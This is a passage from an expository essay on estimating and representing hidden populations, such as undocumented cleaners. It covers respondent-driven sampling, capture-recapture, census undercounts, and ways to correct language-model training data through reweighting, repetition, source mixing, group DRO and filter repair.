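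Visokay, Boudreau and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Recruitment Driven Sampling*, list six assumptions behind this kind of estimate.

| Assumption | How it could fail among undocumented cleaners |
|---|---|
| Participants recruit at random from their contacts | A cleaner gives her coupons to the friends who are least afraid of an interview |
| They report their number of contacts correctly | She leaves out people she wants to protect |
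| A person can enter the sample more than once (this matters little if the sample is a small part of the group) | The survey reaches a third of the cleaners in a small town, each of them once |
| Chains of contacts connect the whole group | A live-in cleaner knows no other undocumented people |
| Recruitment lasts long enough, typically six waves or more, that the choice of seeds stops mattering | Coupons stop coming back after the second wave |
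| Contacts are mutual | A new arrival counts a well-known organizer who has never heard of her |

Volz and Heckathorn concede that the results apply only to the largest connected part of a group. They consider this a minor limitation, since in a random network with an average of five contacts per person, 99% of people belong to that part. But people in hiding don't choose their contacts at random, and a woman who has cut off everyone who knows her status has no chance of being sampled.

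They also argue that choosing recruits for personal reasons does no harm unless the choice is related to what the study measures or to the number of contacts. Such choices may be harmless in a survey about age or bicycles, but they are unlikely to be harmless in a survey about trust in institutions, because someone who distrusts institutions is less likely to bring a coupon to an office.

### Tests on populations that researchers already knew

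Nobody knows the true figures for a hidden population, so an ordinary RDS survey can't show whether the method works. Goel and Salganik simulated RDS on 85 networks that earlier researchers had mapped. One came from Project 90, a study of sex workers, people who injected drugs, and their partners in Colorado Springs, with 4,430 people in its main connected network. The other 84 were friendship networks of schools in Add Health, the survey that Brayne later used to study system avoidance. The simulated conditions favored RDS, because every assumption held exactly and everybody who received a coupon took part. Goel and Salganik ran 10,000 simulated surveys on each network, each starting from ten seeds and stopping at 500 participants.

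Averaged over all those runs, the estimates were typically within 0.05 percentage points of the true values. But a real researcher runs only one survey, and single estimates were often far off. Researchers usually measure this variability with the design effect, which is the variance of an estimate divided by the variance from a simple random sample of the same size. The median design effect was 5.9 in the schools and 11 in Project 90, where design effects ranged from 5.7 to 58.3 depending on the trait.

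Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the size of a simple random sample with the same precision. With a design effect of 11, a sample of 500 participants is about as precise as a simple random sample of 45. For a trait that half the group has, the margin of error grows from about 4 percentage points to more than 14.

This happens because friends resemble each other. Three women recruited by the same cleaner may well work for the same company and have heard the same stories about clinics, so researchers learn less from them than they would from three strangers. And if only a few ties connect two parts of a group, recruitment can stay in one part for several waves, and which part that is depends on chance.

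Survey planners had expected much better precision. In a review of 91 studies that Goel and Salganik cite, more than half had assumed a design effect below 1.5, and all had assumed one below 2.5. The standard 95% confidence intervals understated this imprecision. For the median trait, they contained the true figure 52% of the time in Project 90 and 62% of the time in the schools. Real surveys have also given erratic results. In three yearly RDS surveys of men who have sex with men in Beijing, also cited by Goel and Salganik, the estimated share without a high school education went from 33% to 70% to 66%.

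Still, 45 is a lot more than two, which is roughly the effective sample size of the 2,000 writers in the group of 10,000 by Meng's measure. If the assumptions of RDS roughly hold, an imprecise sample that can reach everyone may be far better than a large one that reaches only those who post.

McCreesh, Frost and colleagues (2012) tested respondent-driven sampling (RDS) in the field in *Evaluation of Respondent-Driven Sampling*. An annual survey of 25 villages in rural Uganda had already recorded the age, religion, wealth and HIV status of most of the 2,402 men who headed households there. Because these men weren't hiding, the researchers could compare the results of an RDS survey with the true figures. Ten seeds and their recruits brought in 927 men in 54 days, in return for soap, salt or school books worth about a dollar.

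The raw sample was similar to the whole population in most respects, but it had too few young men and too few of the best-off. Weighting, which is meant to correct such errors, brought only 31% to 37% of the estimates closer to the truth, depending on the estimator and the sample size. Between 50% and 74% of the 95% intervals contained the true figure.

The weights probably failed because the reported contacts were a poor guide to how the coupons moved. Recruits did have more contacts than the average man (12.1 compared with 9.2), as the theory predicts. But in their interviews, recruiters had named only 30% of the people they later recruited. The sample also included almost 40% of the population, far too much for a method that assumes a small sample. Gile and Handcock (2010) had found in an earlier simulation study that sampling too large a share of the population can by itself cause substantial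 bias.

The men whose HIV status or sexual activity was unknown in the annual survey were also scarce in the RDS sample, probably because men who avoid one survey also avoid the next, even when a friend invites them. If so, RDS misses some of the people it is meant to find.

### Lower design effects and better intervals

Field studies have reported smaller design effects than the simulations. *An empirical examination of respondent driven sampling design effects* (2013) covers nine surveys in six countries that sampled people who inject drugs, female sex workers, men who have sex with men, and transgender women. The design effects ranged from 1.2 to 5.9 and averaged 2.33, and the paper suggests planning for a design effect of 3 or 4.

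This reply is weaker than it looks because a field researcher has only one sample and must estimate the variance from it, often with the same kind of formula that produced intervals that were too narrow. Goel and Salganik could draw thousands of samples from one network and see how much the estimates varied. *Network Structure and Biased Variance Estimation in Respondent Driven Sampling* tested two such formulas on known networks. For one trait, the 95% intervals from the worse formula contained the true value only 36.5% of the time on average. A formula that underestimates the variance also underestimates the design effect. Adults in a large city may cluster less than teenagers in a school, and design effects in the field may really be lower, but single samples can't show whether they are.

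Some planners have become more cautious. *Exploring the roles of men and masculinities in abortion*, the protocol for a survey in Ghana, assumes a design effect of 10, so it calls for 789 men instead of the 79 that a simple random sample would need.

Statisticians have also found better ways to calculate the intervals. The tree bootstrap imitates recruitment by drawing at random, with replacement, from the actual seeds, then from each chosen person's actual recruits, and so on down the chain. Repeating this many times shows how much the estimate depends on which branches happened to grow. *Consistency for the tree bootstrap in respondent-driven sampling* (Green, McCormick and Raftery, 2020) proves that the method is sound in large samples for one class of recruitment trees. But *Neighbourhood Bootstrap for Respondent-Driven Sampling* (Yauck, Moodie and colleagues, 2020) cites findings that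 it can severely overstate the uncertainty, and proposes drawing participants together with their neighbors in the chain. *General Regression Methods for Respondent-Driven Sampling Data* (2020) reports that this alternative did better in simulations. Both methods make the margin of error more accurate without making the estimate itself more precise.

Visokay and colleagues changed how respondent-driven sampling (RDS) recruits people. During the COVID-19 pandemic, they telephoned garment workers in Bangladesh and paid them 10 taka (about 12 cents) for each coworker's number from their call logs. In one part of the study, they called the coworkers whom workers felt most comfortable referring, as in ordinary RDS, and in the other they chose at random from the numbers provided. They compared the results for men with a 2017 survey on six characteristics, such as age, marriage and schooling.

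| Who chose the recruits | Type of 95% interval | Intervals containing the 2017 figure |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Standard | 0 of 6 |
| Participants | Tree bootstrap | 4 of 6 |
| Researchers, at random | Standard | 1 of 6 |
| Researchers, at random | Tree bootstrap | 5 of 6 |

*Results from Visokay and colleagues.*

The better intervals made more difference than the random choice, although this finding rests on only six characteristics and the workforce may have changed since 2017. Random choice also reduced the error of the estimates themselves. However, it requires people to share their coworkers' phone numbers, and Visokay and colleagues do not recommend it for stigmatized groups. Even among garment workers, 30% of the men who talked to coworkers by phone refused to share any numbers. The researchers had to set aside the women's results because the women's network was too disconnected,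 and the networks of women who clean offices alone at night might be too disconnected as well.

A third approach lets participants choose but corrects for their preferences afterwards. Reinoso, Acosta and colleagues (2026), in *Inference from multivariate differential recruitment in respondent-driven sampling data*, build on a correction for a preference about a single trait:

chance of selection ∝ φᵘ × (φ × contacts with the trait + contacts without it)

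Here, a participant is φ times as likely to give a coupon to a contact who has the trait as to one who doesn't, and u is 1 for a person with the trait and 0 for a person without it. If φ is 1, the formula reduces to the number of contacts.

Suppose participants in the sample of ten were twice as likely to recruit a friend who trusts clinics as one who doesn't. The six who trust clinics each know 10 others who do and 10 who don't, so each one's chance of being recruited is proportional to 2 × (2 × 10 + 10), or 60. The four who distrust clinics each know one person who trusts clinics and four who don't, which gives 2 × 1 + 4, or 6. Dividing each group's count by these numbers instead of by 20 and 5 lowers the estimated share who trust clinics from 27% to 13%.

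Reinoso and colleagues extended the correction to several traits at once. In their simulations, the standard estimator had a typical error of 2.6 points when people recruited at random and did not cluster. Strong preferences about whom to recruit raised the error to 10.7 points, and adding strong clustering raised it to 15.3. The best corrected estimator had a typical error of 4.3 points when both were present.

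The correction made little difference when applied to a survey of 375 Venezuelan immigrants in Santiago, Chile, who had reported how many of their contacts were men and how many were in each age group. Estimates of the share of men from six estimators ranged from 43% to 49%, with overlapping intervals. People know their friends' age and sex, but 48 of the 375 participants still gave figures that did not add up. Correcting for a preference for less fearful friends would require participants to report how afraid each friend was of institutions, which they may not know.

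Sometimes the chains are too short for any correction to be reliable. *Evaluation of respondent-driven sampling in seven studies of people who use drugs* (Rudolph, Nance and colleagues, 2024) examined surveys of 2,842 people in rural parts of the United States. Of the 562 seeds, 45% recruited nobody and only 8% started chains of five waves or more. Weighting changed the estimates only slightly, but they could still be wrong, because weights can't make up for parts of the network that no coupon reached. Rudolph and colleagues still found RDS useful for recruiting people, which is easier to defend than using it to produce population estimates.

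### The Kampala survey

The Ugandan villagers and the Bangladeshi garment workers had little to fear from taking part, but researchers also used RDS among men who have sex with men in Kampala, Uganda, where sex between men was illegal. *HIV Infection among Men Who Have Sex with Men in Kampala, Uganda* (Hladik, Barker and colleagues, 2012) describes the survey, which Makerere University, the health ministry and the CDC began in May 2008.

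The staff recorded no names, and participants gave their consent aloud. A scanner turned each man's fingerprint into a code, without storing the image, so the staff could recognize anyone who came twice. Four other groups were taking part in surveys at the same office, so a man seen going in did not reveal which group he belonged to. The staff also turned away anyone who had got his coupon from a stranger.

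In early June the authorities arrested three gay and transgender rights activists at an international AIDS meeting in the city. Recruitment dropped and stayed low until August. After more arrests in September, it dropped again and did not recover. The researchers added six seeds to the original eight and raised the number of coupons per person from two to as many as six. They issued 1,706 coupons, of which 455 came back, and surveyed 300 men instead of the 600 they had planned.

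An estimated 13.7% of the men had HIV (95% interval 7.9% to 20.1%), compared with an estimated 4.5% of all adult men in Kampala. The interval reflects a design effect of 2.3, calculated from the survey's own data. With a design effect of 11, as in Project 90, the interval would have run from about 1% to 27%, and the survey could not have shown that these men were at higher risk than others.

The arrests may have changed who took part as well as how many. The men who kept coming after September were presumably less afraid, or had less to lose, than those who threw their coupons away. Weighting by contacts does not correct for this, because frightened men can have as many contacts as the others. The resulting bias might be small for an HIV rate but could be large for a question about whether men avoid clinics, since the same fear would affect both their answers and their decision to take part,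 and the data would be missing not at random. Even so, the survey produced an HIV estimate for these men where none had been available, and 300 men told researchers things that few of them would have written in public.

### Two lists, and the people on neither

An RDS survey can estimate that a fifth of undocumented cleaners distrust clinics without giving any idea of how many cleaners that is. To estimate the size of a group, researchers often compare two incomplete lists of its members. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from the study of wildlife. A biologist marks some fish, puts them back and later makes a second catch. If a tenth of the second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish in the lake. Khan, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *One-step Estimation of Networked Population Size*, give the formula:

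estimated size = number on the first list × number on the second list ÷ number on both

Suppose a town has 1,000 undocumented immigrants, and researchers estimate their number from two lists, one from a clinic and one from a food bank. Two hundred of the immigrants avoid both places because both keep records. Each list contains 640 of the other 800, and being on one list doesn't affect the chance of being on the other, so 80% of the 640, or 512, are on both. Multiplying the sizes of the lists and dividing by the overlap gives an estimate of 640 × 640 ÷ 512 = 800. The lists together name 768 people, so the estimate accounts for the 32 who are missing from both by chance, but not for the 200 who avoid both places.

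Nothing in the two lists would reveal the error. If a school's list also contained 640 of the 800, comparing it with either of the other lists would give 800 again, and the agreement might increase everyone's confidence in the wrong estimate. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which applies a new version of the method to deaths in Gaza, calls extrapolation from recorded people to unrecorded ones the fundamental problem in this field. Common models for three or more lists can allow for connections between pairs of lists, but they assume that no connection involves all the lists at once, which is false when some people avoid every list.

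Avoidance can also make an estimate too high. Suppose the police list 300 of the 1,000 immigrants and the clinic lists 500. If the lists were independent, 150 people would be on both, and the estimate would be correct. But if people with a police record keep away from the clinic, as Brayne's results suggest some do, the overlap might be only 100, and the estimate would rise to 1,500. According to *A continuous-time Markov chain framework for population size estimation from multi-list data* (2026), a list that records people as they leave the population, such as a register of deaths or emigration, also leads to an overestimate. A list of deportations would probably have this effect, because someone deported in January can't visit the clinic in March.

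Khan and colleagues point out that arrests and hospital admissions are seldom random draws from a hidden population. They also object that finding out who is on both lists requires identifying people, and that participants who have to give up their anonymity may stay away or give false answers.

### Counts that need fewer names

Public health agencies often use a simpler version called the multiplier method, which Fearon, Chabata and colleagues describe in *Sample Size Calculations for Population Size Estimation Studies Using Multiplier Methods* (2017). Researchers hand out a known number of distinctive objects, or count the people who used a service, then divide that number by the share of an RDS sample who say they received the object or used the service. If a charity gave key rings to 300 immigrants and 15% of the sample said they received one, the estimate would be 300 ÷ 0.15, or 2,000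 people.

The charity does not have to name anyone, but the estimate has the weaknesses of RDS. With 300 participants and a design effect of 5.9, the true share could plausibly be between 5% and 25%, rather than exactly 15%, which would put the population size between about 1,200 and 5,800. If people who know the charity's staff are also more likely to get coupons, the 15% will be too high and the size estimate too low.

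Other researchers survey the general public. In the network scale-up method, each respondent reports how many people she knows and how many of them belong to the hidden group. *An Alternative to Crawlers* (2026), which adapts the method to computer networks, gives the basic estimator as the average, across respondents, of the second number divided by the first. This assumes that, on average, the group makes up the same share of people's contacts as it does of the population. If respondents in a city of two million each know 300 people and report an average of 1.5 undocumented cleaners, the estimated share is 0.5%, or 10,000 cleaners.

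This method lets researchers use an ordinary random sample, and no cleaner has to say anything about herself. But respondents can only report what they know. If the cleaners have told half of their acquaintances about their status, the average falls to 0.75 and the estimate to 5,000. Khan and colleagues call these transmission errors and consider them difficult to detect or estimate. The errors are likely to be large for groups whose members have reason to conceal their membership, and the better a group hides, the smaller it will appear. They would be smaller for people who avoid records but are open with their neighbors.

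Khan and colleagues' own method uses a single RDS sample and no official list. Participants describe other group members they know, identifying each by a code made from the person's phone number instead of a name. The code records only whether each digit is odd or even and whether it is below five. Researchers then look for codes that match other participants. In the simplest form of the estimator, if 500 participants drawn at random report 4,000 contacts and 200 of those reports match someone in the sample, the sample is about a twentieth of the group. The group therefore has about 500 × 4,000 ÷ 200, or 10,000, members. An adjusted version corrects for RDS over-recruiting people with many contacts.

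Four digits give only 256 possible codes, so different people can share one, and the method has to allow for false matches. Using more digits would reduce false matches but make it easier to work out whose number it was. In simulations, samples of 250 to 750 people gave reasonable estimates for populations of 5,000 to 40,000. This count would also miss the lone cleaner whom no participant knows.

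### The census undercount

Governments estimate how many people a census missed by comparing it with a second list. After the 2020 census, the US Census Bureau interviewed households in a sample of areas for its Post-Enumeration Survey and matched the people it found with the census records. This method is a form of capture-recapture that official statisticians call dual system estimation. *Dual system estimation using mixed effects loglinear models* (2025) explains that the method assumes being on one list is independent of being on the other, and that statisticians often make separate estimates for different kinds of people so that this assumption is closer to true.

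The Census Bureau reported in 2022 that the census had undercounted Hispanic people by 4.99%, Black people by 3.30%, and American Indians living on reservations by 5.64%. It had overcounted non-Hispanic White people by 1.64%. These are net figures, so people the census counted twice or by mistake offset people it missed. The net undercount for the whole country was only 0.24%, too small to distinguish from zero, because overcounts of some groups offset undercounts of others.

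A family that left a cousin off the census form may have left him out again when the interviewer came. If one of the two lists in the town of 1,000 were a census, it would have counted 640 people. The two-list method would put the undercount at 160 out of 800, or 20%, but the real undercount would be 36%. The 4.99% figure could be too low for the same reason, though nobody knows by how much. The survey also left out people in group quarters, such as prisons, and it gives no separate figure for undocumented immigrants because the census did not ask about citizenship.

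### What a count can tell a corpus builder

An estimate of a group's size can show that a shortage of its text has some other cause than size. If two groups of about 10,000 people have the same language and equally good internet access, but a corpus contains 50,000 posts by one and 500 by the other, the second group's size doesn't explain the shortage. Its members may be avoiding being recorded, or a filter may have removed what they wrote, and the size estimate alone isn't enough to tell which.

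A count of the group also helps with the first part of the coverage formula, the share of people who are not covered. In the group of 10,000, where 2,000 people write publicly, that share is 80%. A very rough count would be nearly as useful. If researchers knew only that the group had between 5,000 and 20,000 members, 60% to 90% of them would not be covered. If trust differed by 40 points between writers and others, the bias would be between 24 and 36 points. However, the developer would also have to know how many people wrote the posts, which a corpus of anonymous accounts does not show.

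A count of a hidden population doesn't measure how the people who write differ from those who don't, which is the second part of the formula. It also doesn't show what members think, which posts in a corpus are theirs, or how much text a model needs to learn about them.

An RDS survey could measure how much trust in clinics differs between people who post in public and people who don't, by asking participants about both. Researchers would not need to know the size of the hidden population. Out of 500 participants, perhaps 100 would post and 400 would not. If the design effect were 5.9 for both groups, the margin of error on the difference would be about 24 points, so a true gap of 40 points could easily appear as 20 or 60. The survey could then establish that the people who post are unrepresentative, but not exactly how much weight anyone's text should get. The estimate would also depend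 on who was willing to bring a coupon to an office.

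## Reweighting the text that already exists

If a developer did find out how much weight each writer's text should get, they could reweight the text, making some examples count more than others in an estimate or in training. This is the cheapest kind of correction because nobody has to collect anything new. The table lists four ways to do it, along with filter repair, which puts back text that a developer's own filters removed.

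| Correction | What the developer changes | What the developer must know |
|---|---|---|
| Post-stratification or importance weights | How much each document counts in training | What kind of person wrote each document, and each kind's true share of the group |
| Repeating documents | How often the model reads a document | Which documents members wrote, and how many repeats the model tolerates |
| Changing the mix | How much of the training text comes from each source | Which sources carry the group's own text |
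| Group distributionally robust optimization | Whose errors the training procedure works hardest to reduce | Which group every training example belongs to |
| Filter repair | What the filter removes | Which of the removed documents were harmless |

### How to calculate a weight

Post-stratification sorts people into types, such as age groups, and gives everyone of a type the same weight. Sarig, Galili and Eilat (2023), in *balance*, which describes survey software from Meta, give a formula that, apart from a scaling constant, is:

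weight = type's share of the population ÷ type's share of the sample

In the group of 10,000 people who fear records, 2,000 write publicly. People under 35 make up 35% of the group but 75% of the writers. If age alone explains the difference between writers and non-writers, weighting the writers by age corrects for it. Each young writer gets a weight of 0.35 ÷ 0.75, or about 0.47, and each older writer gets 0.65 ÷ 0.25, or 2.6. The 1,500 young writers then count as 700 people and the 500 older ones as 1,300. Clinics are trusted by 90% of the young and 10% of the old, so the weighted share who trust clinics is (630 + 130) ÷ 2,000, which is the correct 38%.

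Machine learning researchers call the same ratio an importance weight. The training procedure multiplies the penalty for errors on a document by the document's weight. A developer who wants people to count equally would also have to divide each weight by how much that document's author wrote.

Giving some writers in a hidden population more weight can make up for the members who don't write if several assumptions hold. Some members must write in public, and a developer must be able to tell which texts are theirs. These writers must include every kind of member, and within each kind, they must resemble the people who don't write. All of these assumptions are less likely to hold when members avoid being recorded.

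### Telling who wrote a text

Suppose 1,000 documents in a corpus mention undocumented cleaners. Outsiders such as reporters and police wrote 900 of them, and cleaners wrote 100. If a developer gives every document a weight of 50, the outsiders' documents count as 45,000 and the cleaners' as 5,000. Text about cleaners then counts for far more in training, but outsiders still wrote 90% of it.

To give the cleaners half of the total weight, the developer would weight their 100 documents at 9 and the 900 by outsiders at 1, so the developer has to know which documents are by cleaners. A classifier could look for them, but if it found 80 of the 100 and also mistakenly flagged a tenth of the outsiders' documents, the developer would give the weight of 9 to 80 documents by cleaners and 90 by outsiders. The cleaners would then have 31% of the total weight instead of 50%.

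Real classifiers can do worse than that. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to search 12 collections of training text for African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. Three native speakers with training in linguistics checked 1,054 of the documents from C4. They found features of the language in 44.7% of the texts where the classifier was 50% to 60% confident, but in only 23% of those where it was more than 90% confident. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms and rappers' names. A developer who gave more weight to the highest-scoring documents would have favored the worst matches.

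Even among the C4 texts with genuine features, the annotators judged 51% unlikely to come from a native speaker. Most of these didn't seem to be written by a human, and others came from companies' social media accounts or from forum users imitating the language. If these rates held throughout C4, only about a fifth of the documents that the classifier picked with 50% to 60% confidence would be first-person text.

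Speakers of African American Language are not a hidden population, and a classifier can look for their grammar. Undocumented cleaners have no distinctive grammar in common and have good reason to remove whatever would identify them, so a classifier is most likely to miss the most careful writers. Human readers may not do much better, since the volunteers in the study of queer slang barely agreed on whether an author belonged to the group.

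### Members who appear once or never

Reweighting cannot restore a kind of person who never appears in the data, and a developer may not know which kinds are missing. *On valid descriptive inference from non-probability sample* (2018) notes that researchers have paid too little attention to this problem and outlines a check. The check looks in a second, properly drawn sample for people who have no close match in the data at hand, and treats them as having had no chance of inclusion. For undocumented cleaners, the second sample could be a respondent-driven survey, though these are imprecise. The check also compares people only on what both datasets record, and an anonymous post may reveal nothing about its author's age, job or housing.

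A kind of person who appears once is only slightly better off. Suppose a corpus has text from ten cleaners, one of whom lives in her employer's home. She has to stand in for many others, so she gets a weight of 50, while the other nine get 1. Kish's formula gives the number of equally weighted people who would provide the same precision:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ sum of squared weights

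The effective sample size here is 59² ÷ (50² + 9), or about 1.4. The ten people provide little more information than one person would, because one woman accounts for 85% of the total weight. If she had one bad afternoon at a clinic, the weighted data would present it as the typical experience. The formula also assumes that the weights are unrelated to the answers, so the true effective sample size may be even smaller.

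Survey researchers often limit such weights, which makes the estimate steadier but more biased. With a maximum weight of 5, the effective sample size rises to 14² ÷ 34, or 5.8, but the live-in cleaner now has 36% of the total weight instead of the 85% needed to match her group's share of the population.

### Whether writers resemble the silent

If fear of records keeps people both off the internet and out of clinics, weighting by age, job or housing can leave the estimate of trust in clinics at 70%. A developer could weight by opinion instead. If a survey of the whole group had found that 38% trust clinics, each writer who trusts them would get a weight of 38 ÷ 70, or 0.54, and each one who doesn't would get 62 ÷ 30, or 2.07. The weighted text would then match the survey, but only because the developer used the survey result to set the weights. The developer would need another survey for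 opinions of employers, another for opinions of the police, and so on.

Reweighting might still be worth doing. If distrustful people handle a fever in much the same way whether or not they write, the extra weight would also make the model more accurate about how they handle it. But a woman who describes her distrust on a public forum has accepted a risk that others refuse, and she may handle a fever differently from them for the same reason.

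### Whether a large network responds to weights

Reweighting data changes a weighted average, but it may not change what a neural network does. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell photographs of cats from those of dogs, counting errors on one animal up to 256 times as much as errors on the other. Early in training, the weights changed how the networks classified new images. After enough passes over the training images, networks trained with very different weights gave nearly the same results.

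Weighting probably loses its effect because a large network can learn to classify every training image correctly. Once it makes no errors on either cats or dogs, giving more weight to one kind of error makes little difference. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) formally explained this in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. A replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), again found that the effect fades. Byrd and Lipton restored some of it by penalizing large parameters. Removing some of the images of one animal also had a lasting effect, unlike weighting.

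This is not strong evidence against weighting in pretraining. A language model can't predict every word of a new forum post, and it reads most pages only once or a few times, so it keeps making errors and reducing some at the expense of others. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned a small language model, the results under the most extreme weights took more than 100 passes over the data to settle, while three or four passes are usual. Their finding matters more when a developer repeats a handful of posts until the model has memorized them, because more weight on those posts would then do little.

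Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Upsample or Upweight?* that copying a document 50 times has the same effect as multiplying its penalty by 50 if each training adjustment uses the whole dataset. In practice, each adjustment uses a small batch, so a document with a weight of 50 causes one large adjustment, while 50 copies spread the effect over many batches. In their translation experiments, copying made training steadier and faster, but the model overfitted the scarce language, meaning that it learned the particular examples at the expense of new ones. The best compromise was to copy heavily in the first half of training and stop in the second. Compared with no copying, this improved translation into scarce languages by 3.1 points on a standard score and lowered the common languages' scores by 0.2 points.

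### Repeating scarce documents

Copying text has limits. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models of up to 361 million parameters on the same text up to 16 times and compared them with models that read only new text. On the second pass, a repeated token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a new one. With up to 20 training tokens per parameter, repeated tokens fell to half the value of new ones, on average, at four or five passes. With 300 tokens per parameter, this happened at about ten. Concentrating the repeats on fewer documents, as happens when a few members are weighted heavily, made the results worse.

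Chai and Xiong repeated whole collections. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, came closer to the case of a small group by repeating specialist text up to seven times within a much larger amount of web text. The best number of repeats was about five for mathematics and lower for Wikipedia, computer code and medicine, and it hardly depended on the amount of specialist text. The kinds of text that the models predicted most easily benefited from the most repeats, which suggests that rambling personal posts would tolerate few. But Chai and Xiong found that more predictable sources suffered sooner from repetition. They trained on each source separately, which may explain the disagreement. A developer would have to test how many repeats the posts tolerate.

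A weight of 50 is far beyond any of these numbers. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested heavier repetition by filling a tenth of the training text with copies of a small pool of documents. A model with 344 million parameters did worst with about 155 copies of a pool of 4.5 million tokens. It then did only as well on new text as a model trained without repeats using 67% of the computing power. Fewer copies of a larger pool and more copies of a smaller one both did less damage.

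Repeating a hidden population's text should do much less damage to the whole model. If cleaners' text makes up one part in 100,000 of a corpus, 50 copies bring it to about one part in 2,000, far below a tenth. The risk falls mainly on the people who wrote the posts. Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Data Management For Training Large Language Models*, cite evidence that removing duplicates makes it considerably harder to extract memorized text from a model. Adding duplicates should make it easier, and a post that the model can reproduce may contain a street, an employer or a first name.

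### Changing the mix of sources

A developer who can't identify individual authors can still change how much text comes from each source, for example by taking more from forums and less from news. This mix affects what a model learns. *Olmix* (2026), a framework for choosing the mix, improved results on a set of tasks by 11.6% over training without adjusting it. But *LinMix* (2026) points out that a developer can raise a source far above its natural share only by repeating its text, so the limits on copying apply here too.

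Developers of multilingual models often sample each language with a probability proportional to its amount of text raised to the power 1/τ, where a larger τ favors scarce languages. One multilingual collection has 2,733 billion tokens of English and 1 billion of Swahili. With τ at 3.33, the model trains on about 11 times as much English as Swahili, instead of 2,733 times as much. This requires knowing only how much text each language has. Software can usually recognize Swahili, but there is no comparable way to recognize text by someone who conceals her immigration status.

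A moderate increase may also achieve nothing. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, trained a 70-million-parameter model on web text mixed with biographies of 320,000 invented people. When the biographies made up 20% of the text, the model could recall almost none of the facts in them, even after training on each one about 3,000 times. Above 30%, it began to learn them. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited capacity, which training uses for the web text until the biographies are frequent enough to be worth storing.

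Larger models need a smaller share, and commercial models are far larger than this one, but it is unknown whether a hidden population's text would reach even their lower threshold. Gu and colleagues suggest getting around the threshold by discarding some of the biographies at random or by adding versions rewritten in a more compact form. Both methods make each remaining fact more frequent, so either could help a model learn that a certain clinic never asks for papers. However, discarding writers reduces the variety of a group that has few of them, and rewriting a woman's account as a list of facts turns it into third-party text.

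Choosing the right share is also difficult. Developers usually try several mixes in short training runs and use the best one for the full run. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) showed in *Repetition Mismatch* that this can fail badly for a scarce source, because the same share means far more repeats in a longer run. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, the share that did best in a test with a sixteenth of the training text was 85 percentage points from the best share for the full run. When they also cut the scarce source to a sixteenth, so that the number of repeats stayed the same, the gap fell to 10 points. Their scarce source had more than 100 million tokens, but a sixteenth of the cleaners' 100 documents would be about six, which may be too few for this kind of test.

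### Training for the worst-off group

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, so a small group's errors barely count. Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, minimizes the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

chosen model = the one with the lowest value of max(loss of group 1, loss of group 2, …)

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that requires a group label for every training example but doesn't require the developer to know each group's share of the population. Sagawa and colleagues tested it on three classification tasks in which one group was small and unusual. In one task, that group was waterbirds photographed on land, with only 56 training images.

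| Task | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds or landbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 86.0% |
| Blond or dark hair | 41.1% | 41.1% | 88.3% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 65.7% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

*Accuracy on new examples from the worst-off group, from Sagawa and colleagues.*

Without early stopping, the networks learned nearly every training example in every group, so on two of the tasks group DRO had almost nothing left to improve. Byrd and Lipton had found the same problem with weights. Stopping early, or strongly penalizing large parameters, kept the networks from fitting the training data perfectly. Group DRO then worked well, though average accuracy fell slightly.

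DoReMi, a method for choosing the mix of sources, brought group DRO to language models. According to *Domain Mixture Design via Log-Likelihood Differences for Aligning Language Models* (2026), it trains a small model with group DRO, then uses the resulting weights to select text for a larger one. It compares the small model's loss on each source with a reference model's loss, which should keep text that no model could predict from getting all the weight. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) found that the weights can swing widely during training.

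Group DRO would have the wrong target for undocumented cleaners. If the group label covers all 1,000 documents that mention them, 90% of those documents are by outsiders, and training would mostly make the model better at predicting press releases. If the label covers only the 100 documents the cleaners wrote themselves, the group still leaves out cleaners who write nothing, who don't affect any group's loss however inaccurate the model is about them.

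### Repairing the filters

When a filter removes a group's harmless text, a developer can drop a word list, make a classifier less strict, or replace the filter. This repair only restores what people wrote, so it doesn't depend on the writers resembling anyone else.

Deas and colleagues measured the effect of one such repair, dropping the word list used to filter C4. Their classifier identified 280,604 documents in C4 as African American Language, and 447,032 in a version made without the list, an increase of 59%. But dropping the list restores about 30 million documents in all, roughly 180 for each restored document that the classifier identified as African American Language, and they include much of the abuse that the list was meant to remove. The annotators judged the unfiltered version more likely to contain stereotypes and text unsuitable for a model to produce.

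A more selective repair would keep only the harmless documents, but someone would have to identify them, and the three annotators agreed no better than chance on whether a text reinforced a stereotype. Choosing a different filter is also hard, because 13 of the 16 automated filters that Deas and colleagues tested were more likely to remove African American Language than mainstream English. Few people would have guessed that two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as a model of good text, so a developer would have to test each filter on harmless text by the group in question.

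Suppose a filter removes the text of 400 of the 2,000 writers in the group of 10,000. Of those 400, 300 distrust clinics, and the filter may have removed their text because they swear about clinics. Of the 1,600 writers who remain, 81% trust clinics. A perfect repair would bring that figure back to 70%, which is worth doing, but the true figure for the whole group is 38%, and a developer has no text to restore for the 8,000 people who wrote nothing.

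Filter repair is still the easiest of these corrections to defend. The developer caused the loss, can check the result against the original crawl, and doesn't have to guess what silent people think. It is also fairer to people who took the risk of writing in public.

### The danger of labeling authors

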